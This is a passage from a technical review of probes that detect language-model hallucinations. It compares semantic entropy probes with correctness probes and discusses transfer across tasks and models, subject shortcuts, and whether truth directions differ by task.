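The two conclusions are compatible if transfer depends on how much the tasks differ. Gao and colleagues transferred probes between datasets that all ask for facts. Vaddi and Vaddi transferred them from recalling facts to classifying sentiment or judging whether an action is wrong, which changes the skill, the answer format and what counts as an error. Orgad and colleagues had found the same pattern with ordinary probes, which transferred between fact-recall datasets but seldom beat the logits when transferred between other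 tasks.

The transfer scores alone do not establish Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of hallucination neurons, because the selected neurons varied even within a domain. When the researchers retrained a detector on the same domain with a different random seed, the two versions shared on average only 47% of the neurons that either had selected. With hundreds of thousands of neurons and 1,000 questions, many different groups of neurons can predict the same labels about equally well. A detector may therefore fail on a new domain because training happened to pick neurons that were useful only for the old one, even if other neurons would work for both.

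## How did semantic entropy probes compare with correctness probes on unseen tasks?

Semantic entropy probes detected errors on unseen datasets better than correctness probes in all six runs of the 2024 experiment. Their average lead ranged from 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points, where a point is 0.01. The two probes scored about the same on the training datasets. The experiment covered only factual question answering, and few later studies have repeated it. Most newer comparisons train and test on the same dataset, where correctness probes tend to do better.

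### The 2024 experiment

Kossen and colleagues used questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ Open (questions people typed into Google). The prompts left out any supporting passage, so the models had to answer from memory. Phi-3 Mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B gave short answers of about 15 characters. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B also gave single-sentence answers of about 100 characters, for six runs in all. Difficulty varied widely, with Mistral-7B getting 21% of the SQuAD questions right and Llama-3-70B getting 88.5% of the TriviaQA questions right.

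Both probes had the same number of training examples. On new questions from the training dataset, the average difference between them ranged from 2.0 points in favor of the correctness probe to 2.8 points in favor of the semantic entropy probe, and each probe scored higher in three runs. A tie is a good result for the semantic entropy probe because it trains without reference answers, while the correctness probe trains on the same kind of label that the test uses for scoring.

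Kossen and colleagues measured performance on unseen datasets by training each probe on one dataset and testing it on the other three. The TriviaQA score, for example, is the average for three probes, one each trained on SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. The table gives the semantic entropy probe's lead over the correctness probe for four of the runs, with the layers each probe used.

| Model | Answers | Layers in the model | Semantic entropy probe's layers | Correctness probe's layers | Lead on unseen datasets (points ± standard error) |
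|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | 32 | 28–32 | 12–16 | 10.5 ± 3.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 32 | 21–25 | 25–29 | 9.9 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | 32 | 28–32 | 18–22 | 7.7 ± 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentences | 80 | 76–80 | 31–35 | 6.2 ± 1.9 |

The other two runs, both with Llama-2-70B, gave leads of 7.9 ± 3.0 and 2.2 ± 0.4.

The standard errors reflect variation across only four datasets, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors on either side of the average. The intervals for Mistral-7B and for the Llama-2-70B run with the 7.9-point lead therefore include zero. All six leads are positive, which makes chance a poor explanation, but the runs are not independent because they share the same four datasets.

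The semantic entropy probes were still somewhat less accurate than three methods that use more compute by sampling ten extra answers to each question. One was semantic entropy itself, which the probes approximate. Another was naive entropy, which averages the log probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning. The third, p(True), shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether a proposed answer is true. Only p(True) uses graded examples. Its prompt includes ten, and Kossen and colleagues found that taking them from another task usually made no difference.

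### Could the design have favored semantic entropy probes?

The semantic entropy probes' lead probably did not come from the choice of layers. For each probe, Kossen and colleagues picked the five adjacent layers with the best average AUROC on the training datasets, so the selection used no labels from the unseen task. The correctness probes for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-70B used layers near the middle of the network. Stacey and colleagues later found that correctness probes transfer better from the middle layer than from the last, so in these three runs the selection if anything helped the correctness probes. The correctness probes for Phi-3 Mini and Llama-2-70B used late layers, which may have hurt their transfer. But the semantic entropy probes for Llama-2-70B used nearly the same layers and still did better. In Kossen and colleagues' layer-by-layer plots for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B,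 the semantic entropy probes also led across a range of layers.

Dropping training questions with middling entropy could have favored the semantic entropy probe in one of the six runs. Kossen and colleagues applied this filter to the probe for Llama-2-70B's sentence-length answers, which removed about a quarter of its training data. They kept all the training examples for the correctness probes because the filter did not help those probes. They found the filter unnecessary for Llama-3-70B and did not use it for short answers, so it cannot explain the semantic entropy probes' lead in the other five runs.

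How far the result generalises depends more on the source of the training data. The averages above come from probes trained on a single dataset. According to their captions, the layer-by-layer plots show an easier test, in which the probes were trained on every dataset except the one used for testing, but the main text describes one training dataset and several test datasets. In ProbeDrift, the middle-layer correctness probe for Llama did much better on unseen short answers after training on nine other datasets than after training on one, so the averages may overstate the semantic entropy probes' lead over a correctness probe with more varied training data. The comparison was still fair, because both kinds of probe had the same narrow training data. If the captions are right, the semantic entropy probes also led when both were trained on mixed data.

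Some choices that applied equally to both probes may have made the correctness probe a weak baseline. In the short-answer comparison, both probes took their input from the last token of the answer, a position from which correctness probes transferred badly in ProbeDrift. Concatenating five layers gives 20,480 inputs for 2,000 training examples with Llama-2-7B, and 40,960 inputs for 1,000 examples with Llama-3-70B. Kossen and colleagues fitted the probes with the default penalty on large weights in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. With so many more inputs than examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns, and the damage is likely to be greater if its labels contain more errors. A correctness probe that averaged the answer's tokens or stopped training early might have lost less performance on unseen datasets, but nobody knows how much the semantic entropy probe would have gained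 from the same changes.

The datasets are also more alike than "unseen tasks" suggests. All four consist of factual questions, and the prompts within each run called for the same form of answer. Orgad and colleagues found that even correctness probes can transfer between fact-recall datasets, so a larger change of task, such as from trivia to mathematics or summarisation, would have been a harder test for both probes. BioASQ differs from the others because it contains many yes-or-no questions, and the lead in the Llama-2-7B plots was largest there. BioASQ appears in six of the twelve pairs of training and test datasets, so much of the average could depend on it.

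### Adding a passage that contains the answer

Kossen and colleagues separately tested whether the semantic entropy probe responds to uncertainty rather than to some accidental feature of the questions. TriviaQA comes with passages that make the answers easy for a model to find, but the probe had trained on questions without them. The researchers compared Llama-2-7B's answers and the probe's predictions with and without the passages.

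Average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 without the passages to 0.50 with them. Six equally common meanings would give an entropy of about 1.79, so the model's answers went from being spread over many meanings to mostly sharing one. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy clustered around 0.9 without the passages and also dropped when they were included.

The questions were the same in both conditions, so a probe that only recognised a question's subject should not have changed its prediction. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than subject matter. But adding a passage also lengthens the prompt and changes its format, and the probe might have reacted to those changes. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would have tested this, since they should leave the model about as uncertain as before. The test also does not explain the probe's lead on unseen datasets,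 because Kossen and colleagues describe it only for the semantic entropy probe, and a correctness probe might have responded similarly.

### Two explanations for the lead

One explanation from Kossen and colleagues is that correctness labels are external and noisy, whereas hidden states are likely to represent the model's own uncertainty. As evidence, they report that probes predict entropy labels more accurately than correctness labels on the training datasets.

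Their other explanation is that correctness probes learn features that predict correctness only on the training data. Suppose a model is good at geography and bad at sport. A correctness probe trained on its answers could score well by recognising sports questions, but that would be useless on medical questions. A semantic entropy probe might instead detect something more general, such as the model's failure to retrieve the relevant facts.

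Both explanations may be partly true. The experiment cannot separate them because switching to entropy labels both removes the grader's errors from training and rewards the probe for using different features. The tie on the training datasets fits either explanation. The correctness probe should have had an advantage there because it trained on the property it was meant to detect, but the grader's errors on those datasets could have cancelled that advantage. The tie is also compatible with the correctness probe owing part of its score to shortcuts that help on the training dataset and fail elsewhere.

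### Later comparisons on the training task

The closest later comparisons used newer models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but trained and tested each probe on the same task. In the first, Phillips and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. They trained the probes on 70% of the questions and tested them on 15%. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 training and 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They kept only the MMLU questions that make sense without their multiple-choice options. The table gives average AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

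| Dataset | Models | Semantic entropy probe | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy from samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 4 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 4 | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |
| TriviaQA | 7 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.804 |
| MMLU | 7 | 0.628 | 0.679 | 0.663 |

The correctness probe scored 1 to 6 points higher than the semantic entropy probe on every dataset except BioASQ, where the two tied. In the four-model study, the semantic entropy probe scored higher in only three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, all of them on BioASQ. Each of those comparisons used about 150 test questions, so the smaller differences could easily be noise. But the gap was large in some cases. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, the correctness probe scored 0.888 and the semantic entropy probe 0.779. The two studies share four models and several researchers,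 so they are not independent.

These results are less favorable to semantic entropy probes than the near-tie in 2024. Probe position is unlikely to explain the difference. The probes in both later studies read the last token before the answer, but Kossen and colleagues found that each type of probe performed similarly there and at the end of the answer. A language model graded all the answers in the later studies, whereas Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by word overlap. Better grading would help a correctness probe in training. The studies also used different models, and no study has varied these factors one at a time.

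The semantic entropy probe clearly outperformed the average log probability of the answer's tokens on TriviaQA (0.745 against 0.646) and BioASQ (0.723 against 0.662), but not on MedicalQA (0.610 against 0.622). Like a probe, average log probability needs only one answer, and it requires no training. The comparison matters for transfer because a similar score, sequence probability, did better than correctness probes on the unseen short answers in ProbeDrift. However, sequence probability multiplies the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms. The semantic entropy probe was also trained on the dataset it was tested on, so its advantage may not hold on a new task.

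In the self-distillation study, Phillips and colleagues tested transfer for a related method. They trained a small network to predict, from the last hidden state of the question, how the meanings of the model's answers would be distributed. They represented each sampled answer as an embedding, a vector that encodes its meaning, and used the spread of the predicted distribution as the risk score. A network trained on TriviaQA and tested on MMLU, or the reverse, scored 0.04 to 0.05 AUROC lower on average than one trained on the test dataset.

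This gives some support to the idea that the spread of meanings transfers as a probing target. The loss is small in absolute terms, but the scores were already low. On MMLU, the network trained on the same dataset had an AUROC of only 0.623, so the loss removed a third or more of its margin over guessing. The network also predicts a whole distribution instead of a yes-or-no label, so the result cannot replace a direct comparison of the two targets.

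### Code and retrieved documents

Semantic entropy probes have had limited success on code. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained them for three small models, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. To compute semantic entropy, they grouped sampled programs by behavior instead of by textual entailment. The correlation between the probe's score and whether the code passed its tests ranged from −0.196 to −0.475. The correlations are negative, as expected, because higher uncertainty should go with more failures, but even the strongest accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in correctness. Averaging the entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no training, gave similar correlations of −0.216 to −0.416.

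Rakasi and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should rewrite its code. The model generated new programs until the predicted uncertainty fell below a threshold, up to a limit of five attempts. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, this reduced the solve rate by 3 to 10 percentage points in every configuration. The changes are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests a test set of about 31 problems, so a drop of 3 points would be a single problem. That the solve rate fell in every configuration is more informative than the size of any one drop. Regenerating until the code passed the tests did improve the results.

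The weak correlations could mean that the probe predicts semantic entropy poorly, or that semantic entropy is a poor indicator of whether these models' code works. They do not show that correctness would have been a better target, because the study did not include a correctness probe.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) provides a closer but still not well-matched comparison, using answers based on retrieved documents. It tested semantic entropy probes alongside ITI, a method that relies on probes of attention heads trained with truthfulness labels. Across three models and two datasets, the semantic entropy probes had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.75, and ITI had 0.59 to 0.74. The semantic entropy probes scored higher in five of the six comparisons, usually by a small margin, and about 9 points lower in the sixth. The methods differ in which parts of the network they probe as well as in their targets. Two other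 language models supplied the semantic entropy values for training, and the training data came from the datasets used for testing.

There is very little evidence for models that write long chains of reasoning, and almost none for models that answer questions about images. A direct follow-up to the 2024 experiment would train both probes on the same questions and hidden states, then test them on a different kind of task. Later comparisons keep the task the same, leave out the correctness probe, or change the method along with the target.

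### Moving a probe to another model

The advantage of semantic entropy probes on unseen tasks does not extend to unseen language models. In a pilot experiment, *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on one model's hidden states, including semantic entropy probes, failed to transfer to another model.

In a further analysis, they trained a small neural network to detect false answers from one model's raw hidden states and tested it on another model. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. To see why, they took 5,000 examples and found each one's ten nearest neighbours in each model's hidden states. Two models shared only 3% to 11% of these neighbours. This is more than the 0.2% expected by chance, but examples that are close together in one model are mostly not close together in the other. A probe's weights apply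 to particular directions in one model's hidden states, and those directions may mean something different in another model.

Semantic entropy computed from sampled answers avoids this problem because it uses only their text. Its AUROC averaged 0.70 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.71 on Llama-3.1-8B over seven benchmarks, which included question answering, mathematics, code and tool use. Deng and colleagues recovered part of the lost signal from hidden states by using the relations between tokens instead of the raw vectors. Detectors based on the distances between tokens' hidden states reached 0.62 to 0.67 on unseen models. Their full method, CHORD, learns such relations across tokens, layers and blocks of features.

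Semantic uncertainty may therefore be internal to a model, as Kossen and colleagues argue, even if each model represents it differently. Anyone who switches to a new model has to train a new semantic entropy probe, just as they would a new correctness probe.

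## Do correctness probes learn features of the task instead of correctness?

Correctness probes do learn features of the task to some extent. On several datasets, a classifier given only the question can predict a model's errors fairly well, and correctness probes lose much of their advantage over guessing when tested on subject areas they weren't trained on. It is less clear whether the model also represents correctness differently for each task. Semantic entropy probes could use some of the same shortcuts, but there is little direct evidence on how much they do.

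People often conflate two explanations for why correctness probes fail on new tasks. One is that the probe relies on a shortcut feature, such as the subject of the question, that predicts correctness in the training data but not elsewhere. The other is that the model represents correctness along a different direction for each task, so a probe can detect correctness itself on its training task and still fail on another. Better-balanced training data could remove a shortcut, but if the directions are separate, each new task needs its own labels.

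### A subject shortcut in numbers

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 sports questions, and gets 80% of the geography and 20% of the sport right. A probe that recognises only the subject gives every geography answer the same high score for correctness and every sports answer the same low one. There are 100 right answers and 100 wrong answers, which makes 10,000 pairs to compare:

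- In 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs, the right answer is about geography and the wrong one about sport. The probe ranks these correctly.
- In 20 × 20 = 400 pairs it is the other way round, and the probe ranks them incorrectly.
- In the remaining 3,200 pairs both answers are about the same subject. The probe gives a tie, which counts as half.

The AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80. This is as high as the average that Phillips and colleagues measured for correctness probes on TriviaQA, even though this probe uses no information about any particular answer. Its AUROC is 0.50 within either geography or sport alone. On a new set of questions where the model gets 20% of the geography questions and 80% of the sport questions right, the same probe's AUROC is 0.20.

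Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two parts of such a score:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. Each of Bulut's groups is a set of repeated attempts at one problem, but the formula also works when the groups are subjects. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.32, the AUROC within subjects is 0.50, and the AUROC between subjects is 6,400 / 6,800, or 0.94, so the formula again gives a pooled AUROC of 0.80. We cannot tell from a pooled AUROC alone whether it came from the within-group or the between-group part.

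### Predicting errors from the question alone

Real datasets contain differences of this kind. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, varied sharply by subject, with rates skewed towards 0% or 100%. The form of a question can also predict the label, since a model that guesses will get about half of all two-way questions right and almost no open ones. Gaps in the reference answers can create a shortcut too. If the dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the grader marks other true answers wrong, and a probe can learn to expect errors on such questions.

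Seo and colleagues tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama will answer correctly. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the output. The classifier had no access to Llama's hidden states, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other datasets.

They then removed the shortcuts they could identify. They dropped the two-way questions from some datasets and regrouped the data in some so that the training and test subjects did not overlap. The table compares the question-only classifier with a small neural network trained on Llama's hidden states. The last column shows an uncertainty score based on the probabilities of the most likely first tokens when the model must answer in one word. Each cell gives the AUROC before and after the change.

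| Dataset | Change | Question only | Correctness probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | New subjects | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| Explain | New subjects | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.85 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.62 |
| Mintaka | No two-way questions, new subjects | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | No two-way questions | 0.68 → 0.55 | 0.81 → 0.73 | 0.78 → 0.74 |

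This is the best direct evidence for subject shortcuts. On ParaRel, changing the subjects removed nearly half of the probe's margin over guessing and most of the question-only classifier's margin, while one-word confidence performed no worse. But the probe still performed much better than the question-only classifier, so it was using information beyond the subject. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the probe lost more than the question-only classifier did, so cues that sBERT can detect do not explain the whole loss.

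Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only score from the probe's score and treat the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This estimate is rough because AUROCs are not additive and a small encoder may miss features of the question that a larger model represents.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by using a large model as the outside observer. The paper trains probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states at the end of the question. Across Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, these outside probes usually did as well as probes on the model's own states. They always did in mathematics, and on factual questions only Gemma's own states gave an advantage, which was small. Most of what a probe uses before the answer begins therefore seems to be information that any similar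 model could extract from the question.

The three models' correctness matched on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's correctness from another model's private signals about its own knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Probes on a model's own hidden states now did better than probes on the other model's in all nine factual comparisons, though not in mathematics. The advantage was small. In a later version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three original models.

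However, a probe can use information in the question without relying on a shortcut. Questions about obscure people are harder in almost any subject, so a probe that detects obscurity could still work on a new task. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to names and nouns, much of the predictive performance remained for factual questions and for one of the two mathematics datasets. That performance could come partly from subject area and partly from how familiar the things in the question are.

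*FactCheckmate* (2024) reports accuracies near 50% for a question-only classifier and above 70% for classification from hidden states. It concludes that question difficulty does not explain the probe's success. These results may differ from Seo and colleagues' because of the datasets or the strength of the question classifier. A classifier can miss cues that are present, so the low question-only accuracy is weak evidence that the questions contain none.

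The answers can also contain shortcuts. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined four benchmarks where, in its setup, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. A score based only on the similarity of the two texts reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.98. A probe on such data may simply detect how false answers are worded, a cue that is absent when a model writes its own answers.

Researchers can remove a shortcut if they know what it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* removes prompt length by subtracting from each number in the hidden state the part that a linear function of length can predict. The probe's high AUROC is therefore not a linear readout of length. However, this method only removes features that researchers think to measure. It could also remove subject area, and training a correctness probe on what is left would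 test the shortcut claim more directly than any of these baselines.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

A stricter test is to sample several answers to the same question and check whether the detector scores the correct ones higher. Subject, format and difficulty are the same for every answer, so they can't explain differences in the scores.

Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts, from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its final answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 on the pooled data but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. Bulut also scored 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, which gave an AUROC of 0.873. Most probe studies use one answer per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero in Bulut's formula and the score has no within-problem part.

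Scores based on token probabilities show the same pattern as probes. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several, including the gap between the top two logits. This gap separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.801 when the two answers came from different questions, but only 0.583 when they came from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799 and didn't reveal the difference, because 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

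Even a probe that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to the same question can rely on superficial features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that run their layers repeatedly, a probe combining hidden states with simpler features picked the right answer in 69% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the simpler features alone. But a classifier given only the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%. Correct responses tended to state their final answer later, which is enough to identify the correct response in many of the pairs.

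These tests give little direct evidence about transfer. A detector that recognises hard questions in any subject would have an AUROC of 0.50 when comparing answers to the same question, but would still be useful on a new task. The same is true of semantic entropy, which has one value per question and so cannot separate two answers to it. AUROC within a subject is more informative about the subject shortcut, but studies seldom report it.

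### Different probe directions for seven datasets

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that correctness has a different direction for each task. The researchers used seven datasets: general questions from NQ, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, biology questions from BioASQ, and arithmetic problems from SVAMP and GSM8K. A language model graded the answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, at the token that ends the answer, then compared the seven weight vectors. Other layers and two other models gave similar results.

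The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The exception was TriviaQA and NQ, whose probes had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much performance a probe lost.

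Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different they are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would be far more similar than two random directions, even if they were too different for good transfer.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which most weights are exactly zero. These performed as well as the ordinary probes, but the sparse probes for most pairs of tasks shared fewer than 15% of the dimensions they used. For TriviaQA and NQ, the overlap was above 30%. But low overlap is hard to interpret, because Vaddi and Vaddi's neuron detectors shared less than half of their selected neurons even across two training runs on the same domain.

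A two-dimensional map of the hidden states showed distinct clusters for most tasks, with biology and mathematics clearly separated. The difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the difference between tasks.

Mixed training did not solve the problem, as probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. Azizian and colleagues then built a probe for the seventh task by combining the six other probes' weight vectors, using labels from the seventh task to choose how much of each to include. This probe also did worse than the one trained directly on the seventh task, so part of the best direction for a task lies outside the space that the other tasks' probes span. They also tried a larger model, in which a gate chose among 16 small neural networks for each input. It did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six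 datasets, even when they tuned its settings on the test task.

They also tried raising the probe's cut-off so that it would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on the unseen task. An ordinary probe accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average and 52% of the right ones. The most cautious method accepted only 9% of the wrong answers, but also just 24% of the right ones. Raising the cut-off reduces how many answers a probe accepts without changing their order, so it cannot fix a bad ranking.

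This evidence fits separate directions and shortcuts equally well. A probe's weight vector points towards whatever predicts the labels in its training data. If a trivia probe relies on topic and an arithmetic probe relies on problem length, their weights will differ and their sparse versions will use different dimensions, even if the model has a common direction for correctness that neither probe found. The clusters are also consistent with both explanations, because they show that the hidden states carry plenty of information about the task, which a probe could use as a shortcut. In mixed training, a probe can improve just by learning that the model is good at arithmetic and bad at SimpleQA, which doesn't help on an unseen seventh dataset.

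A single linear probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the seven task-specific probes, which counts against a strong version of the claim that each task has its own direction. Adding up the separate probes' weights worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues take this as a sign that the directions are nearly orthogonal and do not interfere, but adding the weights would also work if the directions partly agreed. Either way, one direction can separate right from wrong answers fairly well on all seven tasks, although the probes trained on six datasets did not find a direction that also worked on the seventh.

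### General and specific directions in the same model

A failure to find a general truth direction does not show that none exists, which is the central argument of *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). The paper hypothesises that a model's hidden states contain truth directions of every degree of generality, including some that work in all domains, some that work in a few, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain learns a blend of these directions.

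One study tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. It also used two other sets. In one, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt tells the model to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction. Probes transferred well among the five kinds of statement, but nearly all failed on the other two sets, with AUROCs around 0.55. A probe trained on the dishonesty set scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. However, a single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them.

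To show that domain-specific directions also exist, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across domains. After removing these and the directions that several domains shared, they still found directions that worked very well in one domain and hardly at all in the others.

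They argue that Azizian and colleagues' correlation of 0.59 was only moderate because ordinary cosine similarity is a poor measure. Hidden states vary a lot in some dimensions and barely at all in most, and a difference between two probes in a dimension that never varies has no effect on their output. They weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

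For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, their weighted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83, and they rank examples in much the same order.

In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The test domain's own probe was nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores correlate highly with its scores will also have a high AUROC. Still, the criticism of Azizian and colleagues stands, because a low ordinary cosine does not show that two probes behave differently.

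These results may not fully apply to correctness probes, because Ying and colleagues' probes judge statements written to be true or false, not a model's own mistakes. Their probes scored above 0.95 in their own domains, and probes for a model's own mistakes rarely come close to that. Most of the statements come in true and false pairs, which largely prevents probes from using a statement's subject to predict its label. With that shortcut largely removed, probes transferred well among five different kinds of truth, as expected if shortcuts cause much of the usual transfer failure. However, another language model wrote most of the statements, so the probes may have detected a style shared by the false ones.

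Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the choice of model also matters. They trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is better than chance. With Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements also transferred to question answering. Some reports of separate directions may therefore reflect older or smaller models, though Azizian and colleagues' main model, Qwen-2.5-7B, was not especially old.

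It is also possible that the general direction is only a sum of domain-specific ones. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction while it processed factual questions. Most domain-specific directions slightly raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one, while the general direction slightly lowered it. A sum of domain-specific directions would be enough to detect errors in the domains that went into it, but we would have no reason to expect it to work in a new one.

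### Weaker truth signals in unfamiliar text

A third possibility is that the signal itself fades. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the surface form of true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on text altered in the same way. Because these probes were not trained on the original wording, a shortcut from that wording could not lower their accuracy.

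The probes' AUROC on the simplest dataset started at 0.96 or higher, but it still fell as the text became less like the model's original training data. Haller and colleagues measured this difference with perplexity, which is how improbable the model finds the text. The decline appeared in all four model families, and it was about as steep on exam questions the model could answer as on the full set. The probes were also more robust to the changes in sociology and marketing than in world history.

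Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of truth depends on superficial resemblance to its training data. But some of their changes to the text are extreme, and a model may understand a badly misspelled sentence less well. A fading signal also can't explain most failures between ordinary datasets. Azizian and colleagues' probes and those in ProbeDrift generally did much better on a dataset when they were trained on it, so the signal was present. But when a probe is moved to a new subject and to unusual text at the same time, it could fail both because the signal is weaker and because the probe doesn't transfer to the new subject.

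### Do semantic entropy probes avoid shortcuts?

Training a probe to predict semantic entropy does not automatically prevent it from learning the subject of the question instead. A model that is bad at sport will usually give more varied answers about sport, so the subject predicts semantic entropy much as it predicts correctness. In the 80/20 example, a semantic entropy probe that detected only the subject could score 0.80 on the training data and 0.20 after the reversal, just like the correctness probe.

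Question format affects entropy even more directly. If every sampled answer is a plain yes or no, there are at most two meanings, so the entropy cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), even when the model is guessing. In the earlier five-question example, the threshold fell between 0.90 and 1.61, so every yes-or-no question would count as low entropy.

Kossen and colleagues suspected that their own probe had learned a feature of the task. On BioASQ with Llama-2-7B, it predicted high and low entropy very accurately even from early layers, where correctness probes usually do poorly. They thought the probe could score well just by recognizing BioASQ's yes-or-no questions. Recognizing them also helps to detect errors, because a weak model gets yes-or-no questions right by luck far more often than open ones.

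This may have inflated the semantic entropy probe's lead on unseen tasks, especially on BioASQ. The probe had seen few yes-or-no questions in the other three datasets, but it could have learned something related, such as how many different answers a question allows. That would be a feature of the question rather than of the model's knowledge, even though it carries over to new tasks. The lead also appeared on the other datasets, so yes-or-no questions cannot fully explain it. Kossen and colleagues did not include a question-only classifier among their baselines, which would have shown how much of the lead could be explained by the questions alone.

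Some evidence suggests that uncertainty depends less on the subject than correctness does. Kossen and colleagues tested their probe with added passages and showed that it did not detect only the subject. In Seo and colleagues' experiments, one-word confidence still performed well when the subjects changed, and it then scored higher than the correctness probe on ParaRel and Mintaka. But one-word confidence is read directly from the model's output, whereas a semantic entropy probe is a trained classifier that can pick up shortcuts during training.

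### What shortcuts and separate directions predict

The AUROC within a subject can help distinguish the two claims. If a correctness probe relies on the subject, its within-subject AUROC should be low even on the training task. If the probe has found a real direction for correctness that works only on that task, the AUROC should be high there and fall to about 0.5 on other tasks.

Balancing the training data so that half the answers are right in every subject and every question format would also distinguish these two explanations. If shortcuts are to blame, the probe's score should fall on ordinary test questions from the training task and rise on new tasks. If each task has its own direction, balancing should make little difference to transfer, and only data from the new task or very similar tasks should help.

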